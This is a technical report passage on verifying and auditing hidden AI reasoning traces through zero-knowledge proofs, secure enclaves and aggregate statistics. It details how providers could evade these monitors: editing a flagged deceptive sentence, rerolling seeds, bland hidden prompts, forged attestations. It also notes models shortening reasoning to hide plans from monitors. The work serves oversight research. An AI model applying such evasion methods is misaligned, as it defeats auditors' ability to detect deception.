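CoIn can't prove that the billed model wrote the hidden trace. A zero-knowledge proof can, without opening any of it. A provider could use one to support either of two claims:

- *Origin*: the model behind a published commitment generated this hidden trace and then this answer.
- *Property*: the hidden trace passes an agreed test, for example that a named classifier finds no deception in it.

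Neither claim implies the other, because a genuine trace may contain a plan to deceive the user and a forged one may show no sign of deception.

Proofs of origin are more advanced. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, because an auditor could then tell whether customers are getting the model that outside evaluators tested.

### Why full proofs are expensive

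To prove that a model produced an answer, the provider rewrites the whole calculation as equations and commits to every intermediate value. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the values were false. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, though checking it takes little. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to produce a proof for LLaMA2-13B, which generated its answer in about 10 seconds.

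FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, is much faster. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model. Even so, FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software.

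FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one a provider would normally run. Proof systems work with whole numbers and exact equations, while language models run on floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a graphics processor may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling. Writing equations for every rounding step would take a lot of computation, so most systems prove an integer version of the model.

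The ordinary and integer versions of the model don't always choose the same words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 replies written by the ordinary version, none matched the integer version's top choice at every token. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

A commitment to secret weights can also stop protecting them after too many proofs. If each proof reveals a few values computed from the weights, an outsider who collects enough proofs can solve for the weights. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for models with public weights, would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve's commitment covers roughly 16 million requests before the provider has to replace it. Replacing it takes about 39 minutes.

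### How FlashProve-Next works

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes checking random parts of the calculation that the provider actually ran. Despite the name, the system doesn't come from the FlashProve team. It works as follows:

1. *Commit.* The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, its hidden prompts, its rule for choosing tokens and the rounding error it allows for each type of operation. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
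2. *Record.* While the model serves customers normally, extra software copies the inputs and outputs of its main calculations. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to this record with a hash tree.
3. *Select.* A hash of the commitments and the answer determines which parts of the record to check, with costlier calculations more likely to be selected.
4. *Recompute.* Inside the zero-knowledge proof, the provider recomputes each selected part from its recorded inputs and the committed weights. The result has to match the recorded output within the rounding limit.
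5. *Check.* Anyone with the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check it. They don't learn the weights, the hidden prompts, the reasoning or which parts the hash selected.

Because the provider opens the weights only inside the proof, Song argues, the commitment never wears out.

The samples come from three pools, which cover the model's processing of its input, its processing of the tokens it generates, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could easily cheat on long prompts. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the model generates 500, generation accounts for only about 5% of the work. The provider could generate all 500 tokens with a cheaper model and still have about 95% of the calculation right.

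The third pool matters most for hidden reasoning. A model normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so a provider could attribute almost any odd token to chance. FlashProve-Next derives the randomness from a committed secret key and random numbers supplied by the customer and the server. This fixes the correct token, except in near-ties, where rounding can change the result. The same rule applies to hidden and visible tokens, so a provider can't attach a tidy reasoning trace that another model wrote afterwards.

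Each answer also comes with a commitment to the reasoning that later turns of the conversation will use. The next proof shows that the model received exactly that reasoning. Today's encrypted blocks don't let customers check this.

### Allowing for rounding

Each check starts from inputs that the running model recorded, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, all 392,928 honest calculations stayed within their limits.

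However, with a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two types of calculation on the smaller model were outside the limit, by up to 31 times. A provider would have to change this setting, which slowed serving by 1% to 3%. Recording the calculations slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by a further 1% to 13%.

False alarms would also leak information. Whether a calculation exceeds its limit depends on hidden values, so a missing proof reveals something about them. If one honest answer in a million failed, someone who sent about a million requests could learn from the failures. Song therefore aims for no failures, which requires the provider's software to stay within its rounding limits on every input.

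Checking calculations one at a time leaves a loophole, because multiplying any weights by zero gives zero. In one test, a cheating provider skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs. This saved 38% of the work, but only 0.011% of the calculation looked wrong. Song therefore counts a calculation as bad if any step leading to it, up to three levels back, is bad. The paper gives two figures for how much of the work this flags, 38% in the text and 98.7% in a table. Only the second is above the default threshold of one half. The default-mode test described below went back only one level.

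### What the tests achieved

Song produced complete proofs for Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, in two modes. In the default mode, the provider computes the hash that selects the samples. In the other, an auditor obtains the provider's commitment and then supplies an unpredictable number, called an external seed, to select the samples.

| | Default mode | External seed |
|---|---|---|
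| Samples per pool | 105 | 51 |
| Graphics card | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | RTX 6000D |
| GPU time for the proof itself | 3,752 seconds | 450.2 seconds |
| Total time, including preparation | 3,878 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 150 MB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 12 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Hidden reasoning tokens covered | 116 | 0 |

The faster result is less relevant to hidden reasoning, because the model reached its token limit and the run recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. The default-mode proof covered some reasoning, but the whole exchange was only 152 tokens. Producing that proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer.

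Song's abstract also reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds, but for a small test circuit with 64 rows. The program used in that test can't yet check a proof of a full answer, so Song used a slower one for the times in the table.

The system caught every attack in a separate set of 13 tests, which included altered weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. But larger models remain mostly untested. A proof for a 4-billion-parameter model used only four checks of computation and two of token choice. A provider that replaced half the tokens would pass both token checks a quarter of the time. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component and used public weights.

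To limit the computation, Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers after the provider has committed to all of them. Proving would then use about as much computing power as serving. That might deter a provider from routinely substituting a cheaper model, but 99% of traces would have no proof.

### The soundness calculation

The arithmetic is the same as for CoIn's random checks. If half the work in one pool is bad, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 2^−105. In the default mode, a provider that dislikes the selection can change a random salt, hash again and get a new one. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts over the life of the service:

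2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or about 1 in 2.2 trillion.

The target error for the whole system is 2^−40. With 104 checks per pool, sampling alone would use up that allowance and leave no room for other errors in the proof, so each of the three pools gets 105 checks, for a total of 315. An external seed prevents easy retries, so Song assumes only 2^30 attempts and accepts a larger error of 2^−20, which reduces the number to 51 checks per pool.

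The guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half the work in a pool or half the generated tokens. Song acknowledges that the proved statement would still be true if a provider skipped or replaced just under half. In practice, cheating on that scale would almost certainly fail, because every selected item has to pass. If 49% of the work were bad, a provider making 2^64 attempts would have about a 1 in 275 billion chance of succeeding.

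Smaller cheats are much easier to hide. If 10% of the work is bad, 105 checks miss all of it about once in 64,000 attempts. An attempt takes very little computing, so a provider could keep trying until one succeeded. With an external seed, the provider couldn't retry, and the same cheat would pass only about 0.5% of the time, even with that mode's fewer checks.

Changing 1% of a reasoning trace could be enough to hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a monitor flags a 20-token sentence about deceiving the user while the model is writing a 2,000-token trace. The provider replaces the sentence with a harmless one and lets the model continue. All the later computation is genuine, and only 1% of the tokens break the rule. The checks miss this substitution 35% of the time in the default mode, so the provider would need about three attempts to avoid detection. With an external seed, the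 checks miss it 60% of the time.

Lowering the threshold helps, but the work increases quickly. Song calculates that a threshold of 10% needs 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work. By the same formula, a threshold of 1% would take about 7,200 checks in each pool. The example trace has only 2,000 tokens, so the provider would do better to prove every token choice.

### What the proof leaves out

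Song acknowledges that the system isn't designed to catch small edits. It also doesn't prevent a provider from changing the server's random number until the model produces a trace the provider likes. If one trace in ten mentions deception, running the model again will usually produce a genuine trace that doesn't, with a valid proof. Requiring the server to commit to its random number before it receives the request would make this harder.

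The proof also doesn't detect when a model strategically shortens its reasoning. If the model writes down less of a plan, the trace is still genuine, but a monitor has less to find. Version 1 excludes text from other models, including the summaries that customers see. A provider could commit to the summarising model and prove its output separately. This would show that the summary came from that model, but not that it was accurate.

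Hidden prompts leave another gap because an auditor can confirm that the provider used the committed prompt but can't read it. If the prompt instructs the model to keep its reasoning bland, the proof will still pass. The auditor would need to inspect the prompt separately or get a proof about its contents.

The remaining exclusions mainly concern providers trying to save money. Song doesn't try to verify that outside tools returned true information. A provider could also fake part of the model's processing of a long prompt and still pass the local checks. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt in an 80-layer model, while only about 4% would register as bad. Nobody has measured how much this shortcut would harm the answers.

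### How far to trust the result

FlashProve-Next is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Song, who has published the code and measurements. Song also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify parts of the argument, including the number of samples needed at each threshold, how errors add up across the stages of the proof, and the result that an honest provider's token always passes if the provider's software stays within the rounding limits.

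Several important parts remain unchecked. Song hasn't shown in Lean that the code implements the protocol in the paper, and assumes the underlying commitment scheme is secure. The argument about how rounding errors spread rests on a written proof and tests. The fast version, which produced the 450-second proof, also lacks a complete proof that it reveals nothing about the hidden data. The secrecy argument applies to the slower design.

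FlashProve has a related problem, according to Help Net Security. Its paper, Lean version and working code are separate, and the team doesn't promise that they match. Outside cryptographers would need to examine either system before a regulator could rely on it.

### TensorCommitments

In February 2026, Baser and colleagues published an approach that takes much less computation. The provider treats the model's intermediate values as a grid of numbers, finds a polynomial that passes through all of them, and commits to it with a single short value. The verifier then picks points on the grid, and the provider reveals the values there with short proofs that they match the commitment.

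For LLaMA2-13B, FlashProve-Next took 98.6 milliseconds to generate a proof and 12 milliseconds to check it, adding about 1% to the time needed to run the model. It detected 96.02% of attacks. It is fast largely because it checks only a few layers. A program selects the layers where tampering is most likely to affect the answer, plus some at random so that a provider can't safely tamper with the rest.

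*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with hash trees and random paths through the calculation. The method cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds on Llama-2-7B and a small image model.

TensorCommitments depends on assumptions that are hard to meet in an audit of a closed model:

- The verifier needs the weights to recompute the selected values, and providers of closed models won't hand them over.
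- Someone trusted has to create the public parameters from secret numbers and then destroy those numbers. Anyone who kept a copy could prove false values.
- The provider has to reveal the inputs to each selected calculation. If the selection includes the first layer, those inputs may identify tokens in the hidden trace, just as opened embeddings do in CoIn.

The detection rate also comes from a particular set of simulated attacks, so other attacks might evade detection more often. TensorCommitments is better suited to a customer who rents computers to run an open model than to a regulator checking hidden reasoning.

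### Proving what a trace contains

None of these systems has produced a proof that a hidden reasoning trace has a particular property. FlashProve-Next comes closest because it already commits to the hidden tokens, but version 1 excludes external classifiers. Song suggests that a provider could include a classifier by committing to it as a separate model.

To show that a classifier found no deception, the provider would have to prove three things together:

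1. The text given to the classifier is the trace behind the commitment in the proof of origin.
2. The provider converted the trace correctly into the classifier's own tokens.
3. The agreed classifier, run on those tokens, returned "no".

Without the first part, the provider could run the classifier correctly on a harmless text. The third part requires a proof of the classifier's own computation. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable kind of tool, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for models in ONNX, an open format that many machine-learning programs can read.

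Spot checks are poorly suited to this task because a provider might reverse a yes-or-no verdict by changing one of the last steps, a tiny share of the computation. The proof would have to cover those steps every time, or cover the whole calculation, as FlashProve does.

A full proof may be affordable here. The auditor and provider can agree on an integer classifier from the start and measure its error rates, so the difference between the integer and floating-point versions is no longer a problem. Suppose a provider has ten million traces a month, averaging 3,000 tokens each, and the classifier is as large as Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's measured speed, about 105 H100s could prove all the verdicts in a month. A smaller classifier would need fewer.

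FlashProve would need changes before it could be used for this audit. It handles texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and it hides the model's weights but lets the verifier see the input text. The audit would have to hide the trace given to the classifier, though the classifier itself could be public.

Simpler properties would take less computation to prove. FlashProve-Next's design includes a text-search program that finds the phrases at which a model must stop writing. The same technique could prove that a phrase doesn't appear in a hidden trace. However, Song doesn't propose this use, and the current implementation rejects custom stop phrases.

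An ordinary zero-knowledge proof can't keep the classifier secret from the provider, because the provider has to run the classifier to construct the proof. If both sides trust the hardware, a secure enclave could hide the classifier from the provider and the trace from the auditor, with far less computation.

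## Secure enclaves that run an auditor's test on the traces

An auditor who uses a secure enclave instead of a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attacks published in 2025 showed that the auditor also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine.

### How an audit would run

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of a provider's 10,000 coding-agent traces from one week mention switching off a monitor. The regulator wants to keep its classifier secret, and the provider wants to keep its traces secret. An audit could go like this:

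1. The two sides agree on a short program that loads the traces and the classifier, runs the classifier on every trace and outputs one number.
2. One of them starts the program in an enclave.
3. Each side gets evidence from the hardware that the enclave is running this program and nothing else.
4. The provider encrypts the traces, and the regulator encrypts the classifier, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
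5. The enclave sends both sides the count, with a signed statement linking it to hashes of the program, the classifier and the traces.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key that protected its memory.

The regulator and the provider might both learn that the classifier flagged 37 traces, but the provider would not learn which ones unless the two sides had agreed to reveal that.

### Remote attestation step by step

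The owner of a computer can normally read its memory and replace its software, so both sides need evidence that the host hasn't done either. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an enclave supplies it. Applied to this audit, the procedure has seven steps:

1. *Keys in the chip.* The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
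2. *Measurement.* As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes cover the firmware, the operating system and the audit program.
3. *A fresh key pair.* The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
4. *Challenge.* The regulator sends a random nonce, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
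5. *Report.* The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the enclave's new public key and the nonce.
6. *Verification.* The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, looks for the nonce and compares each hash with the expected value.
7. *Release.* If everything matches, the regulator encrypts the classifier with the enclave's public key and sends it. The provider makes the same checks before sending the traces.

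The report has to include the public key. Otherwise, a dishonest host could pass on a genuine enclave's report while collecting the data on an ordinary machine.

A hash is useful only if someone can match it to source code that people can read. Developers do this with *reproducible builds*, which give everyone who compiles the source the same program and therefore the same hash. The regulator can compile the source or rely on someone else to do it. One honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer for that part, but they can reject chips that run versions older than an agreed minimum.

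Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved software allows remote login, an administrator can change it after the chip has signed the attestation report. Enclave software therefore has to leave out remote login and restrict outgoing messages.

### Tests that need a GPU

A phrase search can run on an ordinary processor, but a classifier that has to recognise a plan to deceive may itself be a large language model, which in practice needs a GPU. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. It works alongside a processor running a *confidential virtual machine*, an enclave large enough for a whole operating system. Intel's technology for this is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The regulator has to check attestation for both the processor and the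 GPU, because the traces pass through both.

GPU enclaves reduce speed by less than 5%, by the figure that both papers cite, which is a tiny overhead compared with FlashProve's.

Memory is a tighter limit. An H100 with 80 GB can hold a classifier with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each. A classifier as large as Llama 4 Maverick would need at least five such GPUs, even at one byte per parameter. If an enclave is spread over many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model or the data.

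Outsiders also find it hard to examine Nvidia's part of the system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, say the obstacles include proprietary components, undocumented functions and complex interaction between the processor and the GPU.

### OpenMined's pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has supported the real trials closest to this approach. Its PySyft software lets two organisations submit code and confidential data, approve each other's submissions and run the code on the data in an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines enclaves with other tools, including zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy.

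In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested the process with harmless stand-ins. GPT-2, an old public model, took the place of a confidential Anthropic model, and five rows of the CAMEL-bio biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential test questions. Each side also supplied an invented version of its data in the same format, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code, along with rules for its inputs, outputs and running conditions.

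The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the data, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, which was very small.

The next pilot used confidential material. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, supplied unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google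 DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

The pilot protected weights, prompts and responses, and its technical report doesn't mention reasoning traces. A trace audit would also need a different rule for what the enclave outputs, because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses, whereas a trace audit has to prevent the auditor from reading the traces.

The pilot also left AVERI relying on Google in several ways. PySyft's design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google's model used proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all the code. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Finally,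 Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues present the last two gaps as work for future versions, and say that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing costs do. The US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software in evaluations that must meet developers' security requirements.

### Attestable Audits and its measured overhead

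*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with a stricter output rule, under which the test returns a single aggregated result. The provider sends an encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can reach. It then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. In a trace audit, the auditor would instead supply the model and the provider would supply the data.

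The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran without a GPU. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. They compared it with three setups that had no enclave:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
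| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, Nvidia L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much because it needed a larger machine. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but those prices show that this is the ratio for four cores without an enclave. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from doing without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

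The model was compressed to four bits per parameter to fit into the enclave's memory. It then answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor who compressed a classifier this way would need to measure its error rates again.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses related methods in a commercial service. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process requests too demanding for a model on the user's phone or computer. The requests contain personal data, and Apple promises that even its own administrators can't see them.

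Apple records the hashes of all the software that runs on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested hashes match an entry in the log. Apple can't secretly run a special version for one user, because the device would reject software that wasn't in the log. A log of audit programs would protect a regulator in the same way from a provider that altered the program for one audit.

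Researchers can check that Apple's log of software versions is consistent and run the software on a Mac with the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple publishes each version's software within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner, so a device may trust a version before outsiders have had a chance to examine it. A regulator could avoid this by insisting on inspecting the audit program first.

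Apple also limits what the servers can output for maintenance to metrics and log messages in formats specified beforehand. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging.

Nobody appears to have published an enclave audit of hidden reasoning traces. TRUST (Huang et al.) audits traces, but protects them by dividing them among auditors and batching traces from several providers to obscure their source.

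### How much the answers can reveal

The enclave hides the traces while the test runs, but the result can still reveal part of them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 1,000 answers can reveal up to 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of a trace at eight bits per character.

An auditor would need far fewer questions to find a password. A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. An auditor who could ask whether it came before or after a given point in alphabetical order would halve the possibilities each time and find it within 38 questions. A random 128-bit key would take 128 questions.

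A single run can reveal just as much if it returns a separate verdict for each trace. A hostile test with access to a whole batch of 1,000 traces could ignore the agreed question and use its verdicts to spell out 125 characters of one of them. The output format determines how much a test could smuggle out in the regulator's example:

| Result for 10,000 traces | Possible results | Maximum information |
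|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every trace | 2^10,000 | 10,000 bits |
| The exact number flagged | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| The number flagged, rounded to the nearest 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Whether the test flagged more than 50 | 2 | 1 bit |

These limits also apply to a test designed to leak the traces, so a fixed format protects the provider even when it can't inspect the classifier. The format has to cover everything that leaves the enclave, including error messages, which the program can make identical for every failure. Timing can also leak information, since a test might run for an extra hour whenever it found a particular name. The program can prevent this by releasing every result at a scheduled time.

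Even a one-bit answer can be sensitive, such as whether a named company asked a model about a takeover, so the provider also needs to review the questions. PySyft supports this by running code only after both sides approve it. The reviewers have to compare each question with earlier ones, because answers that look harmless separately can reveal private information when combined. For example, subtracting a count for all customers except one from the count for all customers gives the excluded customer's count. Adding random noise to the counts can hide that difference.

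The parties also need a limit on the number of runs. An enclave that erases its memory at shutdown can't enforce one, because it has no record of earlier runs. The provider can keep count, since no test runs without its approval. But a provider that could refuse at any time might stop the audit as soon as the results looked bad, so the parties should agree on the number of runs and the permitted kinds of question before the first run.

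### False traces and hostile tests

An enclave can prove what a program did with its inputs, but not where the inputs came from. The audit program can stop if the traces don't match the commitments the provider logged earlier, but it can't detect gaps or false entries in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues describe another protocol that could help prevent false traces. It runs the model itself inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the prompt and the response. A provider could include the reasoning trace in this statement, so that each trace had evidence of its origin from the moment the model generated it. The audit program would then accept only traces with a valid statement.

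The provider would have to serve its models from enclaves all the time for this to work. Apple's service is evidence that a company can do this commercially, but the largest models need many GPUs working together. Google's pilot used one GPU and a small model, and the team lists larger clusters as its next step. Even then, an auditor would need another way to detect traces that the provider left out.

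The auditor could also be dishonest and submit code that copies the traces. A sandbox without network access stops the code from sending the copies over the network, and a list of approved functions limits what the code can do if the provider can't read it. It is simpler to make all the code public and keep only the classifier's weights secret. Weights are numbers that the public code multiplies and adds, so they can't open a network connection. The auditor could still train the classifier to search for trade secrets instead of deception, but a fixed output format would limit the leak to a few bits per run.

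Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off. If the provider hosts it and receives the result first, the provider could switch the enclave off before the auditor learns of a bad result. The enclave should therefore encrypt the result for the auditor and send it before revealing anything to the provider.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these protections depend on the attestation report coming from a genuine enclave. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that showed this can't be taken for granted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had a fully trusted, up-to-date status. Someone with such a key can sign a false report that an approved program is running in an enclave. The researchers ran GPU workloads without enclave protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

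The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

It affected products from three manufacturers:

- *Intel.* Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable server processors, along with Xeon 6. The attack broke both TDX and an older enclave technology called SGX.
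- *AMD.* The researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP enclave on a Zen 5 EPYC server processor, despite a feature that AMD had introduced against earlier attacks.
- *Nvidia.* Its confidential GPUs depend on the enclave in the accompanying processor, so forged processor reports also undermine the GPU's attestation, as the researchers explained to readers quoted by SecurityWeek.

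Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had affected Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, which use an older type of memory.

Intel said that its products still aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it couldn't fix its current processors with an update to their internal software. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position on physical attacks and says it doesn't plan to provide mitigations. Users therefore have to trust the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the machines.

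Some attacks use only software and don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026 an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP called Fabricked. It could let a malicious cloud host read and change an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw like this, auditors can reject machines without the update, but they can't be sure that earlier reports from vulnerable machines were genuine.

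### When the provider owns the building

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. A provider that audits its traces in its own data centre both runs the chip and controls the data. Only the chip manufacturer, which secures the chip, remains independent of the provider, and manufacturers don't promise protection from someone who can open the server.

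The consequences of a successful attack depend on who hosts the machine:

| Host | What the host could gain |
|---|---|
| Provider | The auditor's secret classifier and the ability to forge a result |
| Auditor | The provider's traces |
| Independent company | Both sides' secrets and the ability to forge a result |

The provider already has the traces, so it can host the audit without exposing them further. However, a forged report could make a false count look genuine to the auditor. An independent host has less reason to cheat, but the provider would have to send it the traces, and a hardware attack at the host's site could expose them.

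After TEE.fail, some operators began checking where servers are located. Secret Labs, which runs services on enclaves, joined other companies in a scheme called Proof of Cloud, whose members verify that one another's machines are in data centres that prevent physical access. This protects customers from someone running a server at home, but not from the owner of the data centre. Google, for example, could pass the check with a machine in its own data centre.

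Apple plans for attackers who can reach its servers. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Apple also prevents its network from directing a particular user's requests to a chosen server, so that compromising a few machines doesn't expose that user.

An audit could borrow both ideas. An independent observer would inspect and seal 100 machines, and the auditor would choose one at random after the provider had committed to the traces. A provider that had secretly compromised five of them would have a 5% chance of getting one it controlled. The auditor would have to reject a report from any other chip, because the provider could have signed it with a key stolen from a genuine chip.

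Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the service now also runs on Google Cloud, so Apple has to protect machines in another company's buildings. These machines use Nvidia GPUs, Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge the evidence. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

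An auditor could also run the same test on enclaves from two manufacturers and compare the results. The provider would then have to compromise both enclaves to forge matching results, although the TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking either enclave exposes the confidential data. In a provider's own building, the data at risk would be the auditor's classifier, since the provider already has the traces.

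## Aggregate statistics about reasoning: from Clio to published monitorability figures

An enclave can count traces without exposing them, but the count is useful only if it measures what the auditor cares about. Providers have already dealt with part of this problem when studying how people use their products. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them.

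### How Clio works

Clio takes a large sample of conversations and processes it in six steps:

1. *Extract.* A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. *Group.* Clio converts one of these answers into an embedding and sorts similar conversations into groups.
3. *Drop small groups.* It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cutoff.
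4. *Describe.* A model reads sample conversations from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. *Check.* A model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the groups that fail.
6. *Arrange.* Clio sorts the remaining groups into broad and narrow categories for analysts to browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, so they can find problems nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used Clio to uncover a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and banned the accounts. Coordinated abuse of this kind can be impossible to recognise from any single conversation.

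To test accuracy, Anthropic ran Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics it already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic analysed 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in Clio's final groups. It used a strict definition of private information that covered small organisations, such as a business with 15 staff.

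The privacy result is weaker than it sounds, because 5,000 conversations can form at most 100 groups when each group must have at least 50. If 3% of all groups leaked something, a sample of 100 would still contain no leaks about 5% of the time.

The minimum size also protects people only if the accounts in a group belong to different people. Someone with 49 accounts could fill them with conversations resembling a target's, so that the target's conversation would complete a group of 50. Any detail in the summary that the attacker hadn't written would then come from the target. The attacker would need access to the summaries, which an outside auditor would normally have.

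Tamkin and colleagues built and tested Clio for conversations. Applying it to reasoning traces would mainly require different questions in the first step, such as whether the model considered evading a monitor. The privacy checks would also need to catch more private information, because models often write private values in their reasoning that they leave out of the answer. The published study excluded business customers and everyone using the API, whose agents produce many of the traces that matter most for safety.

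### What differential privacy adds

Clio's privacy protections depend on instructions to a model and on tests of how well the model follows them. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee, but found it hard to apply to detailed written summaries.

A procedure is differentially private if its results would be almost as likely without any one person's data. The privacy parameter, written ε (epsilon), defines "almost". For any two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and any set of possible results *S*:

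P(result in *S* with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in *S* without the person)

The same limit applies with the two datasets swapped. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10% chance without someone's data can have at most a 27% chance with it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

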